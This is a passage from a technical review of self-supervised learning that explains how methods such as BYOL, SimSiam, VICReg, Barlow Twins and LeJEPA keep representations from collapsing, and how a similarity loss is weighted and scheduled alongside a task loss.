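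Labels can prevent collapse in place of a predictor. *Mean Teacher*, an older semi-supervised method, has no predictor. It trains a classifier on a few labels and also matches its outputs to those of a moving-average copy. Grill and colleagues point out that BYOL without its predictor is essentially Mean Teacher without the labels, and BYOL collapsed when they removed the predictor. In the model, too, a similarity loss without a predictor always shrinks the encoder, so only the task loss can stop the shrinking.

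### How fast the predictor must learn

A real predictor starts at some arbitrary value and has to catch up with the encoder. Tian and colleagues analysed this race. In one dimension, let s = w² be the strength of the representation, and let α be the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's. With a stop-gradient and no weight decay or task loss, and up to a constant factor in time,

dh/dt = αs[1 − (1 + σ²)h]

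ds/dt = 2hs[1 − (1 + σ²)h]

The representation grows when h is below its best value, because the bracket is then positive, and shrinks when h is above it. Dividing the second equation by the first gives ds/dh = 2h/α, so s − h²/α stays constant during training. The starting point therefore determines the final strength. The table assumes σ² = 0.5, for which the best h is 0.67, and a starting strength of s = 0.1.

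| Predictor's relative speed α | Final s if h starts at 1 | Final s if h starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (collapse) | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the middle column the predictor starts too large, so the encoder shrinks until the predictor has come down to 0.67. At α = 1 the predictor never reaches 0.67, because its gradient is proportional to s and it learns more slowly as the representation shrinks. The same feedback occurs between the encoder and the task head.

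In the right-hand column, the predictor starts small and the representation grows. De Melo Costa and colleagues likewise found that small initial predictors protect against collapse. A very fast predictor hurts in this case because it reaches its best value before the encoder has grown much. Tian and colleagues use this to explain why SimSiam's accuracy drops if the predictor is updated too often.

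BYOL can avoid collapse without a moving average if its predictor learns fast enough. In experiments without the average, doubling the predictor's learning rate raised accuracy from 5.5% to 62.8%, and multiplying it by 10 gave 66.6%. The predictor has to learn fast relative to the layers below it. In another set of runs, a tenfold predictor rate gave 66.9%, but accuracy was only 8.3% when the projector's rate was also ten times higher. Grill and colleagues suggest that the moving average helps in the same way, by changing the target slowly enough for the predictor to keep up.

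A predictor that is always optimal avoids complete collapse but doesn't give the best features. Grill and colleagues computed the best linear predictor for every batch, without averaging, and got 52.5% accuracy. Tian and colleagues tried something similar with BYOL on STL-10, a smaller image dataset, and got 41%, compared with 74% to 75% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent. The reason may be the lack of growth shown in the bottom row of the table, although errors in estimating the predictor from limited data could also contribute.

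Weight decay has two opposite effects in this theory. It gradually shrinks s − h²/α to zero, which ties the encoder's strength to the predictor's. On STL-10, removing weight decay lowered BYOL's accuracy from 74.5% to 70.6%. But weight decay also makes the collapsed state stable. Once s has settled at h²/α, a direction avoids collapse only if h is large enough. With σ² = 0.5 and a decay rate of 0.05 in the model's units, the minimum h is 0.054. If the decay rate exceeds 1/(4(1 + σ²)), which is about 0.17 for this σ², every direction collapses.

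The moving average also changes the best h for the predictor. While the encoder is growing, the target lags behind it and is smaller, so the best h is smaller too. It then rises as the target catches up, which Tian and colleagues compare to an automatic curriculum. However, the moving average slows training, and if the target lags too far behind, more weak directions can shrink to zero.

They then used the theory to design a predictor that needs no gradient training. Their method, *DirectPred*, computes the correlation matrix of the representations and sets the predictor's strength along each eigenvector to the square root of the eigenvalue, plus a small constant. This strengthens weak directions and weakens strong ones. In one dimension, for example, the rule without the constant is h = w (for positive w). The representation grows if w is 0.1, because the predictor is then well below 0.67,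 and shrinks if w is 1, because the predictor is then above 0.67.

After 300 epochs on ImageNet, DirectPred reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor. The linear theory led to this working algorithm, which is good evidence that the theory describes part of how these methods work.

### A quantity that training cannot change

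In the last table, both columns approach the starting value of 0.1 as the predictor gets faster. Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this for self-prediction in reinforcement learning, where the second view is the next state of the environment.

The model has a finite number of states. A matrix Φ has one row per state and k columns, so each row is a state's representation and each column is a feature. A k × k matrix P predicts the next state's representation, so ΦP contains all the predictions. The theorem assumes that P is always the best linear predictor for the current Φ, that a stop-gradient prevents gradients from flowing through the target, and that training takes infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, the *Gram matrix* ΦᵀΦ, which contains the squared length of every feature and the inner product of every pair, keeps its initial value.

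The proof takes three lines. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions ΦP.

1. Because P is optimal, changing it cannot reduce the loss, so ΦᵀG = 0.
2. Because of the stop-gradient, Φ changes only through the predictions, so dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ.
3. Hence Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0, and the derivative of ΦᵀΦ is zero.

Every update is perpendicular to all current features. The features can rotate, but their lengths and the angles between them stay fixed, so two features that start out different cannot become identical.

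Tang and colleagues tested the assumptions in 100 randomly generated environments, with two features that started at right angles. The features stayed nearly perpendicular under the full algorithm but drifted towards each other if gradients flowed through the target or if the predictor contained random errors. The researchers also saw partial collapse at ordinary, finite learning rates. A step of size η adds a term proportional to η² to the Gram matrix, and over many steps these terms can change the angles between features.

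The theorem prevents features from merging, but different states can still end up with the same representation. Tang and colleagues give an example, for a different purpose, with two states and a 90% chance of switching between them at each step. Suppose a single feature starts at 1 in one state and 0 in the other. Under their equations, it changes until its value is 0.71 in both. The sum of its squared values stays at 1, as the theorem requires, but the representation no longer distinguishes the states. With k independent features, only one combination can become constant across states, so at least k − 1 directions still vary across them.

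Ni and colleagues extend the result to agents that see only part of their environment, but neither theorem includes a task loss. In joint training, the task loss and weight decay can both change the Gram matrix. We can conclude at most that the similarity loss doesn't shrink it further, as long as the predictor tracks the features as they change. This is harder in joint training because the task loss also changes the features.

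### Rival explanations

Grill and colleagues argue that if BYOL's predictor is optimal, the encoder's update follows the gradient of the variance that remains in the target once the encoder's output is known. Discarding information can never reduce that variance, so they expect a constant encoder to be unstable. The two-weight model is consistent with this, since the remaining variance is the same for every non-zero w and jumps up at w = 0.

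Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between training the encoder to match a fixed target vector for each image and recomputing those targets. This explains where the stop-gradient comes from, but not why the alternation avoids the constant solution.

Building on the work of Tian and colleagues, Liu, Suganuma and Okatani offer a third explanation in *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* (2022). They argue that the predictor and stop-gradient impose a hidden constraint that makes the dimensions of the representation uncorrelated. Barlow Twins and VICReg use an explicit penalty in the loss for the same purpose. During training on ImageNet, the feature correlation matrices of BYOL and SimSiam moved towards the identity matrix, as did those of Barlow Twins and VICReg. When Liu and colleagues removed the stop-gradient and added the constraint as an explicit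 penalty, accuracy was comparable to that of the original methods.

That experiment shows that an explicit constraint can replace the stop-gradient. It is weaker evidence that BYOL works through decorrelation, since two methods can reach similar features through different mechanisms.

In all of these explanations, the networks do not simply minimise the similarity loss, because the stop-gradient removes the part of the gradient that would make the target more predictable. Tian, Tang, Grill and their respective colleagues also agree that the predictor must adapt quickly to the encoder. Under Tang and colleagues' theorem, the spread of the representations stays the same during training, whereas in the other two linear accounts training reshapes it.

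Measurements favour the view that training reshapes the representation. When Tian and colleagues trained BYOL on STL-10, some eigenvalues of the correlation matrix grew while others shrank towards zero. When Grill and colleagues removed the length normalisation from BYOL's loss, the length of the projector's outputs rose rapidly for 100 epochs and levelled off at around three million, even though shrinking the outputs would reduce a plain squared distance. Accuracy was still 67.4%. The conservation theorem is probably best read as describing the limit of a perfect predictor, which practical training doesn't reach.

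### Choosing where to stop the gradient

SimSiam and BYOL treat the two views of an image symmetrically, so each view is the target in one half of the loss. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, describe a method, first presented in 2023, that chooses the target more carefully:

1. Pair each image in the batch with another image, and compute two views of both.
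2. Measure the four distances between a view of one image and a view of the other.
3. Find the closest pair. Apply the predictor to these two representations and the stop-gradient to the remaining two.

Suppose representations are points on a line, with two crops of a dog at 1 and 4 and two crops of a cat at 5 and 9. The closest pair is 4 and 5. The method pulls 4 towards 1 and 5 towards 9, so the dog and cat move apart even though the loss only pulls points together. Pulling 1 towards 4 and 9 towards 5 instead would bring the dog and cat closer together.

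On ImageNet the method raised SimSiam's accuracy from 67.9% to 69.4% and BYOL's from 69.9% to 71.1%. Choosing the target at random made little difference to either algorithm, but the opposite choice did serious harm. On CIFAR-10 the opposite choice made SimSiam collapse to chance accuracy, while BYOL did not collapse. The two algorithms differed only in BYOL's use of a moving average, so averaging evidently gives some protection of its own when a predictor is present.

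Lee and Lee also removed the predictor. Ordinary SimSiam and BYOL then collapsed, but the guided versions did not, so a predictor is not strictly necessary, although the guided versions were more accurate with one. Guided stop-gradient compares different inputs, which the two-weight model leaves out, so this result doesn't contradict that model, in which a stop-gradient alone always leaves some decay. Comparing inputs also makes the method closer to contrastive learning. That could be a drawback in joint training, because the method would also push apart two photos of the same species. Lee and Lee did not test it with a task loss.

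More recent work has focused on the predictor. In 2026, De Melo Costa and colleagues proposed a transformer predictor that passes its input through almost unchanged at the start of training. They report higher effective rank and accuracy than with standard predictors on tabular and image data. They also describe current alternatives to a moving-average target, including frozen teachers. A frozen teacher removes the collapsed solution in the same way as BYOL's random target, but can supply much better features to predict.

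### Where the protection runs out

Li and colleagues, who found partial collapse in a ResNet-18 despite SimSiam's safeguards, also compared several SimSiam networks trained on all of ImageNet.

| Network | Parameters | Representation size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 512 | 30.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 512 | 16.8% |
| 50 layers, narrow | 31.9 million | 512 | 17.5% |
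| 26 layers, wide | 16.0 million | 2,048 | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2,048 | 68.1% |

Width mattered far more than depth or the number of parameters. The researchers suspect that the network can lose more information at each additional narrow layer. BYOL did not show the same sharp drop on small networks, which again suggests that the moving average helps. Changing the order of the data to mix streamed new images with repeated old ones also raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by as much as 18 percentage points. The linear theories predict none of these results because they don't account for a network being too small for its data.

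Joint training with a small encoder and SimSiam's safeguards is therefore risky, particularly on a large and varied dataset. The task loss might reduce this risk, but none of these ablations included one.

Even a perfect predictor does not protect the features that a task needs. Suppose an encoder has a single output, z = w₁ · colour + w₂ · shape. Both features have a signal variance of 1, but the view variance is 1 for colour and 0.01 for shape, as in the earlier example. If the two weights start out equal, the best predictor is h = 0.66. The similarity gradient with a stop-gradient is then

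colour: 2hw₁(2h − 1) = +0.44w₁

shape: 2hw₂(1.01h − 1) = −0.44w₂

Gradient descent weakens the response to colour and strengthens the response to shape by the same amount. The sum w₁² + w₂² stays constant, as the conservation theorem requires, but the encoder ends up responding only to shape. A classifier that has to recognise coat colour would lose the information it needs, even though the variance of the representation would still look normal.

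If the encoder had two outputs that started out independent, it would keep both features, because the best predictor could then treat each one separately and the gradient would be zero. But photos vary in far more than 512 ways, so a real encoder can never keep every feature. Self-prediction in reinforcement learning has the bias towards predictable features described earlier, and Tang and colleagues prove a version of it for symmetric transitions. The task loss has to counteract this bias, so the similarity weight λ still matters even with every safeguard in place.

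## How do variance, covariance and distribution penalties prevent collapse?

Stop-gradient methods make it hard for training to reach a constant encoder, although that encoder still minimises the similarity loss. Other methods add a penalty that is large whenever representations bunch together, so a constant encoder no longer minimises the total loss. Gradients can then flow through both views.

### VICReg's three terms

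*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) builds such a loss from three terms. For a batch of n inputs with two views each, Z holds the embeddings of the first views and Z′ those of the second. Each embedding has d numbers.

- *Invariance* is the usual similarity loss: s = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²
- *Variance* penalises any dimension j whose standard deviation over the batch is below 1: v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + 0.0001))
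- *Covariance* penalises dimensions that vary together: c(Z) = (1/d) Σ Cov(zʲ, zᵏ)², summed over all j ≠ k

The total is

L = λ·s + α·[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + β·[c(Z) + c(Z′)]

with λ = α = 25 and β = 1 in the main experiments. The table applies this to four photos and two dimensions. Both views of each photo have the same embedding, so the similarity loss is zero in every row.

| Representation | Embeddings of the four photos | v | c | Total loss |
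|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dimensionally collapsed | (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (−1.5, −1.5) | 0 | 2.78 | 5.56 |
| Constant | (0, 0) four times | 0.99 | 0 | 49.5 |

The variance term can't distinguish the first two rows because it is computed separately for each dimension, and the second dimension may be a copy of the first. An encoder could compute one feature, copy it 8,192 times and incur no variance penalty. The covariance term penalizes these copies but is zero for a constant encoder, so the method needs both terms.

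The variance term uses the standard deviation for a reason. For n values with standard deviation σ, the gradient of the standard deviation has length 1/√(n − 1) whatever σ is. The gradient of the variance has length 2σ/√(n − 1), which fades just as the values come together. Bardes and colleagues warn that embeddings collapse if the variance takes the place of the standard deviation. (Because of the added 0.0001, the push fades below a standard deviation of about 0.01, and an exactly constant batch receives none.)

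Adding a variance term removes the critical similarity weight from the earlier two-weight model. The similarity loss's pull on the encoder weight w shrinks along with w, but the variance term's push doesn't, so the push is stronger near zero. At σ² = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and λ = 9, the task error was 0.93 without a variance term. Adding one with α = 1 lowers the error to 0.68, and α = 9 lowers it to 0.35, close to the noise floor of 0.33. When both weights are large, the standard deviation of the representation settles at 0.75·α/λ, up to a maximum of 1. The variance weight therefore has to increase in proportion to the similarity weight.

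### What the early ablations found

Bardes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs with different weights, then fitted a linear classifier.

| Invariance (λ) | Variance (α) | Covariance (β) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 68.1% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 68.3% |

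The first three rows agree with the four-photo example. The fourth is more surprising because adding a covariance penalty to a combination that worked made training collapse. This is probably because shrinking the embeddings also lowers the covariance penalty. If all 8,192 dimensions are copies with standard deviation σ, that penalty is 8,191σ⁴, and at equal weights it balances the variance term at a σ of only 0.03. Ziyin and colleagues also predict collapse when the variance weight is too small, using a linear model with a smooth substitute for the variance term. With β at 1, training also collapsed when either λ or α was 10 and the other was 1. Neither explanation fits well with the run where the variance weight was the higher of the two. Bardes and colleagues report only that very different values of λ and α made training unstable.

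The variance term also improved other methods. It raised SimSiam without batch normalisation from 35.1% to 67.3%. Without batch normalisation or a predictor, SimSiam collapsed, but it reached 56.8% with the variance term and 66.1% with both penalties. BYOL gained about one point, which might mean that it slowly loses variance during normal training. After 1,000 epochs, VICReg reached 73.2%, the same as Barlow Twins and slightly below BYOL's 74.3%.

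### Barlow Twins, whitening and negatives

Barlow Twins, the source of VICReg's covariance term, combines agreement and spread in one matrix. It standardises each dimension over the batch and computes Cⱼₖ, the correlation between dimension j of the first view and dimension k of the second. The loss pushes this matrix towards the identity:

L = Σⱼ (1 − Cⱼⱼ)² + β · Σ Cⱼₖ² (second sum over j ≠ k)

In the four-photo example, the loss is 0 for the healthy batch and 2β for the collapsed one. For the constant batch, each correlation is 0/0. Implementations add a small number to the denominator, which makes each correlation 0 and the loss 2.

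*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that the diagonal terms in Barlow Twins reward agreement between views, whereas VICReg's variance term is computed on each view separately. This matters when the two branches differ. With separate weights for each branch, VICReg's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 66.5% and Barlow Twins' fell from 68.7% to 64.2%. Because Barlow Twins standardises the embeddings, its loss also leaves their scale unconstrained, so they can shrink until rounding errors matter.

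*Whitening* imposes the same condition by transforming the embeddings before computing the similarity loss. It multiplies them by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix, which makes all dimensions uncorrelated with variance 1. Hua and colleagues tested decorrelated batch normalisation, which works this way. The matrix inverse takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate of it.

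Contrastive methods spread representations by pushing each input's embedding away from those of other inputs, called *negatives*. They need many negatives, drawn from a large batch or a stored queue. Without labels, some of these will show the same species as the original input.

*Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Huang, 2026) instead models the embeddings of both views together as one Gaussian vector z with covariance Σ. The log-determinant of Σ measures the volume the embeddings fill. The paper points out that if Σ is estimated from the same batch, the average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z equals the number of dimensions, however well the views match. This term is meant to pull matching views together, but because it is constant, it gives the encoder no training signal.

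### SIGReg and LeJEPA

Variances and covariances describe a distribution only partly. If one dimension is the square of another that is symmetric around zero, their covariance is zero although one determines the other. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, therefore compare the whole distribution of embeddings with a standard Gaussian that has equal variance in every direction. Their penalty is called *SIGReg*, for sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation. Each training step works as follows:

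1. Draw random directions of length one, typically 1,024 of them.
2. Project the N embeddings of the batch onto each direction, which gives N ordinary numbers x₁ to x_N per direction.
3. Compute their *characteristic function*, φ̂(t) = (1/N) Σⱼ exp(i·t·xⱼ), at 17 values of t between −5 and 5. This function determines a distribution completely.
4. Compare it with the Gaussian's, exp(−t²/2), by integrating the squared difference over t with a weight that favours small t. Multiply by N. This is the *Epps–Pulley test* from statistics.
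5. Average over the directions, and draw new ones at the next step.

Testing one-dimensional projections is enough in principle, because two distributions that agree in every such projection are identical. For example, if two dimensions are copies of each other with variance 1, the projection onto their diagonal has variance 2 and the projection at right angles to it has variance 0, so neither matches a standard Gaussian.

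With the weighting in the published code, a batch drawn from a true Gaussian scores about 1.06 on average, whatever its size. A batch with every embedding at zero scores 0.41·N, or 105 for 256 images. Complete collapse is therefore very expensive. The total loss is

L = (1 − ρ)·L_sim + ρ·SIGReg

with a recommended ρ of 0.05. VICReg is roughly the special case in which the test checks only the mean and standard deviation of each projection.

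LeJEPA used SIGReg to prevent collapse in place of a predictor, a stop-gradient and a moving-average teacher. A ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier. On a ten-class subset, about 50 network designs from eight families all reached between 91.5% and 95%.

The argument for a Gaussian is less convincing in joint training. Balestriero and LeCun prove that equal variance in all directions is the safest choice for a linear classifier when the later task is unknown, because any unequal distribution would make the classifier more biased on some task. In joint training the task is known, and an unequal distribution may suit it better.

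### How strictly SIGReg enforces its target

SIGReg is much weaker against dimensional collapse than against complete collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) confined batches of 256 embeddings to a subspace and moved the points within it to minimise SIGReg. In 64 dimensions, every batch that used only 48 of them passed SIGReg's test, as did 90% of those that used only 32. In 256 dimensions, a batch that used only 64 passed.

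More projections don't help, because sampling noise hides the defect. If embeddings use r of d dimensions and have the right total variance, the variance of a projection differs from one direction to the next. The size of that difference, measured as a variance, is

2(d − r)/(r(d + 2))

For r = 48 and d = 64, this is 0.010. Random sampling contributes about 2/N, which is 0.008 for 256 examples and 0.002 for 1,024. With 1,024 examples, the test did reject the 48-dimensional batches.

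Das and Chaudhari's test probably overstates the weakness, because an encoder can't arrange the points of each new random batch as precisely as they did, and a weak push can still add up over thousands of steps. But the effective dimensionality of real LeJEPA embeddings also stayed far below d throughout training. The similarity loss may have contributed, since it works against the Gaussian target. Images whose views disagree add less to the similarity loss if their vectors are short, so length comes to depend on content, whereas in a standard Gaussian length is independent of direction.

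Das and Chaudhari propose *PolarReg*, which controls the distributions of the lengths of image embeddings and the angles between them, but lets the two depend on each other. On ImageNet-100, SIGReg reached 78.9%. A first version of their penalty reached 80.0% when it also enforced independence and 81.0% when it did not, and the final version reached 82.4%. On the full ImageNet, a mid-sized vision transformer trained with PolarReg scored 75.5% after 100 epochs, compared with 72.1% for LeJEPA. A strict Gaussian distribution thus seems unnecessary, and a good spread of directions may matter more.

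### LeWorldModel

World models trained without rewards have no task loss to help prevent collapse. *LeWorldModel* trains one on video frames and actions. Its loss is the squared error of the predicted next embedding plus a SIGReg penalty with weight 0.1, and gradients flow through the target embedding. To plan, the model simulates many action sequences and picks the one whose final embedding is closest to the goal image's embedding.

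LeWorldModel is compared mainly with PLDM, which learns its encoder with a seven-term loss derived from VICReg, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen pretrained encoder. On Push-T, where an agent pushes a block into position, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's and also higher than DINO-WM's. A linear readout of the block's angle had a correlation of 0.90 with the true angle, compared with 0.75 for PLDM and 0.98 for DINO-WM. On a 3D task with a robot arm and a cube, DINO-WM did slightly better. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

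It did worse than both on the easiest task, Two-Room, where an agent moves between two rooms. The paper tentatively attributes this to the SIGReg penalty, which pushes embeddings toward a Gaussian in 192 dimensions, while the environment's state has only a few.

Even an encoder that met the target could produce embeddings that are bad for planning. Suppose a robot's only state is its angle θ on a circular track, and the embedding consists of cos kθ and sin kθ for k from 1 to 96. These 192 numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the effect of a known step along the track is exactly predictable. But two positions only 2° apart have a cosine similarity near zero, as do two positions on opposite sides. A planner that measures distance to the goal in this embedding would get almost no guidance until the robot was nearly there. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in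 Two-Room.

### Very small batches

All the penalties so far estimate spread from the current batch. With four examples, an ideal encoder with 8,192 independent dimensions of variance 1 would have an average VICReg covariance term of about 2,730 by chance. With 2,048 examples, it would be about 4. At the smaller batch size, the covariance penalty mostly measures noise, and the encoder can easily reduce the penalty by shrinking the embeddings.

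IConE, by Almpanakis and Kreshuk, moves the penalty out of the batch. It stores a trainable vector, or *anchor*, for every training image and adds three terms with equal weights:

- 1 minus the cosine between two views of an image
- 1 minus the cosine between each view and the image's anchor
- the average of max(0, cosine)² over all pairs of anchors in the dataset

The encoder is only pulled towards its anchors, while the third term pushes the anchors apart. That term is 1 if everything collapses to one vector, and about 0.0013 for randomly spread anchors in 384 dimensions, even with thousands of images. Because the table covers the whole dataset, the push is the same with one image per batch as with 64. The table takes up less than 8 megabytes for 5,000 images, but comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation for very large datasets.

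Almpanakis and Kreshuk tested frozen encoders on six sets of 3D medical scans with a nearest-neighbour classifier. With batches of four, IConE averaged 63.6% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes), compared with 55.8% for DINO, the next best, and 50.8% for VICReg. With batches of 64, IConE's lead over VICReg shrank to 3.4 points (62.5% against 59.1%). On 2D images, VICReg performed best at larger batch sizes. Replacing IConE's third term with VICReg's penalties or SIGReg, applied to the anchors, changed accuracy by only one or two points. The stored anchors therefore seem to matter more than the form of the penalty.

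### Adding a penalty to a task loss

Most of these results come from training without labels or rewards. One exception is the benchmark by Munia and colleagues, where Barlow Twins did poorly in joint training on chest X-rays and skin lesions, so a penalty on the embeddings evidently doesn't guarantee a useful task head.

Goulão and Oliveira added a classification loss to VICReg, usually with a weight of 0.1, that trained the encoder to produce features from which a classifier could tell whether three game frames were in the right order. Of five pretrained encoders, this one gave the best reinforcement learning results on most summary measures, though not on the median, and its scores varied more. The order labels came from the recordings, and the later training on rewards did not include the VICReg penalty. The study therefore supports combining VICReg with a classification task, but provides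 little evidence about combining it with rewards.

A supervised version of IConE replaces cross-entropy with a loss that pulls images towards a trainable anchor for their class and a penalty that pushes the anchors apart. On 2D scans with batches of four, it averaged 82.4%, compared with 78.2% for cross-entropy. The model of Yao and colleagues had no such penalty, so its trainable class vectors only attracted and eventually merged. In supervised IConE, the penalty would be at its maximum if all the anchors merged.

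#### Encoder or projector

VICReg applies its penalties after an *expander*, a projector that widens the representation from 2,048 to 8,192 dimensions. According to Bardes and colleagues, the expander can discard whatever differs between views, so the encoder doesn't have to, and decorrelating a nonlinear expansion also reduces dependencies in the representation that covariance can't detect.

A penalty applied after a projector only indirectly protects a task head that reads the encoder's output. It rules out a constant encoder, because the projector's output would then be constant too. But it still allows dimensional collapse, because a nonlinear projector can turn a single number into many uncorrelated ones, as the sines and cosines on the circular track did. Normalisation layers in the projector can also cause problems, as they did in *SADL*. But *LeWorldModel* needs a projector because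 the layer normalisation at the end of its encoder interferes with SIGReg.

Applying the penalty directly to the encoder's output protects the vector that the head uses, but it conflicts directly with the task loss whenever the task calls for a different distribution. IConE has no projector either, but its penalty acts only on the anchors, and the encoder's output spreads out because it follows them.

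#### When the task needs few directions

The animal classifier has ten classes and 512 dimensions. If every direction has variance 1, the total variance is 512. The ten class averages span at most nine directions, so differences between classes can account for at most 9/512, or 1.8%, of the variance. By comparison, in the best run of Oh and Lee's supervised experiments, about 89% of the variance was between classes.

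This needn't hurt the classifier, because a linear head can use the nine useful directions and ignore the rest. It is a bigger problem for methods that use distances, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier or a planner, because irrelevant differences dominate the distances. The problem is less severe with VICReg than with SIGReg, because VICReg's variance term sets only a minimum, so the variance along directions that separate classes can grow well beyond 1.

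A smaller projector is one way to apply the penalty to fewer directions. In LeJEPA's tests with a large vision transformer, shrinking the projector's output from 1,024 to 64 dimensions raised accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. Those runs had no task loss, but they suggest that a penalty on a modest number of dimensions can be enough.

#### Tuning the extra weights

VICReg has two loss weights besides the similarity weight. Bardes and colleagues reduced the search by fixing β at 1 and keeping λ equal to α. The values they chose for ImageNet also worked on three small image datasets. PLDM has six loss weights to tune. LeWorldModel has one, which its developers suggest finding by repeatedly halving the search range. This works only if performance has a single peak as the weight varies.

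Researchers disagree about how sensitive LeJEPA is to its weight. Balestriero and LeCun describe performance as stable, but Das and Chaudhari point out that ImageNet-100 accuracy differed by up to 7.7 points between the weights tried in the original experiments. PolarReg used the same settings in every experiment. None of these searches included a task loss, which adds at least one more ratio to choose, so the published defaults are only starting points for joint training.

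### Spread out but irrelevant

A penalty on the overall distribution of embeddings does not control which input gets which embedding. Dinh and Vo raise this objection to SIGReg, which they otherwise consider one of the best-founded protections against collapse. In the extreme case, an encoder could memorise its training images and assign each one a random Gaussian vector, the same for both views. These vectors would satisfy SIGReg and make the similarity loss zero, but they would contain no information about what the images show.

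In joint training, the task loss and the similarity loss both influence which of the well-spread representations the model learns. The task loss pushes the model towards those from which the head can predict the label. The similarity loss can push it towards others, and a small example shows when this second effect is stronger.

Suppose an encoder has a single output, a penalty holds the variance of that output at 1, and the target is colour. As before, colour and shape each have a signal variance of 1, and their view variances are 1 and 0.01. If a share p of the output's variance comes from colour and the rest from shape, then

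L_task = 1 − p/2 and L_sim = 0.02 + 0.98p

The total loss is linear in p, so the best encoder uses only one of the two features. It represents colour when λ is below 0.51 and shape when λ is above 0.51, in which case the head can predict nothing. The penalty makes the result worse, because with neither the penalty nor weight decay, the encoder could have reduced its response to colour at any λ and the head could have compensated.

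With two outputs and a covariance penalty, the encoder must represent both features whatever λ is. But real photos have more features than an encoder has outputs, so some competition between features remains, as with stop-gradient methods. A feature the task needs is safest if the encoder is wide, if views barely alter the feature, or if losing it would raise the task loss a lot. In the earlier example, where two species differ only in colour, losing colour would raise the task loss only a little.

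## How should the two losses be weighted, scheduled or separated?

Developers have to choose the similarity weight λ whichever safeguard they use. The simplest method is to hold λ constant during each training run, try several values, and keep the one that gives the best task performance.

### Why a good λ doesn't transfer

A λ that works in one project can be badly wrong in another, because the right value depends on the relative scales of the two losses. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017) point out in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* that the best weights depend on the units of measurement. If a network predicts distances in centimetres instead of metres, its squared error becomes 10,000 times larger, and λ has to grow by the same factor to keep the balance.

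The balance between the losses also depends on how each one is averaged. Summing a squared distance over 512 dimensions gives a loss 512 times larger than averaging over them. If only 10% of the examples have labels, dividing the task loss by the size of the whole batch instead of the number of labeled examples shifts the balance as much as multiplying λ by 10.

Switching between cosine similarity and squared distance changes the scale of the loss again. For two representations of length r, the squared distance is 2r² times the cosine loss. With 512 dimensions of variance 1, r is about 22.6 and the factor is 1,024. This factor changes as representations grow or shrink during training, so a λ chosen for one loss can't be converted to the other with a fixed multiplier.

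Even two cosine losses on the same model and data can need very different weights. For LLM-JEPA, the best λ for Llama-3.2-1B on regular expressions was 1. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, repeated the task with a new similarity loss, and the best λ was 0.02. Their loss takes the final-layer vectors h at three random positions s < r < t in one text and penalises a bend in the path between them:

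L_sim = 1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)

The two views are therefore neighbouring stretches of the same text. This loss also has a collapsed solution, in which the vectors of every text move along the same direction.

As λ increased, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. Huang and colleagues put the peak between 0.01 and 0.08 in most cases, though an appendix says 0.01 to 0.8, probably a misprint. Of the thirteen best values they list, nine are in the narrower range, and all are between 0.0025 and 0.16. For Llama 3 models, the best value fell as model size increased, from 0.02 at one billion parameters to 0.0025 at eight billion, but three models are too few to establish a rule.

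Above the best λ, accuracy sometimes dropped steeply and varied much more between random seeds. Partial collapse in some runs could produce this pattern, but accuracy alone isn't enough to confirm it. The token loss stayed level while λ rose from 0 to 0.08 and the similarity loss fell from about 1.4 to 0.6, so developers have to tune λ on task accuracy instead.

### Schedules

A constant λ is most likely to cause collapse early in training, before the head has learned anything. Training on the task loss first and raising λ later, as Laine and Aila did for the Π-model, reduces this risk. The speed of the increase also matters. The table uses the two-weight model without weight decay, with σ² = 0.5 and both weights starting at 0.1.

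| Schedule | Task error |
|---|---|
| λ = 100 from the start | Still 0.99 at t = 100, and 0.5 at about t = 280 |
| λ = 0 until the task is learned, then 100 at once | Falls to 0.33, jumps to 0.99, and takes about 180 units of time to return to 0.5 |
| λ rises steadily from 0 to 100 by t = 280 | About 0.4 by t = 2, and stays there during the rise |

The sudden switch undoes nearly all the learning because the encoder weight shrinks a hundredfold before the head can adjust. With the slow rise, the encoder weight also ends up small, at about 0.04, but the head's weight grows as the encoder weight shrinks, which preserves most of the signal.

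A ramp can't prevent collapse if the final λ is too high. In this example, with a weight decay of 0.1 on the head, the critical λ is 10, so a ramp that ends at 20 leads to a representation of zero however slowly it rises. A ramp also doesn't change the views, so if they alter a feature that the label depends on, the similarity loss will start to erase that feature once λ is large enough. And if a deep network's weights are already so small that weight decay holds them near zero, changing the schedule won't restore them.

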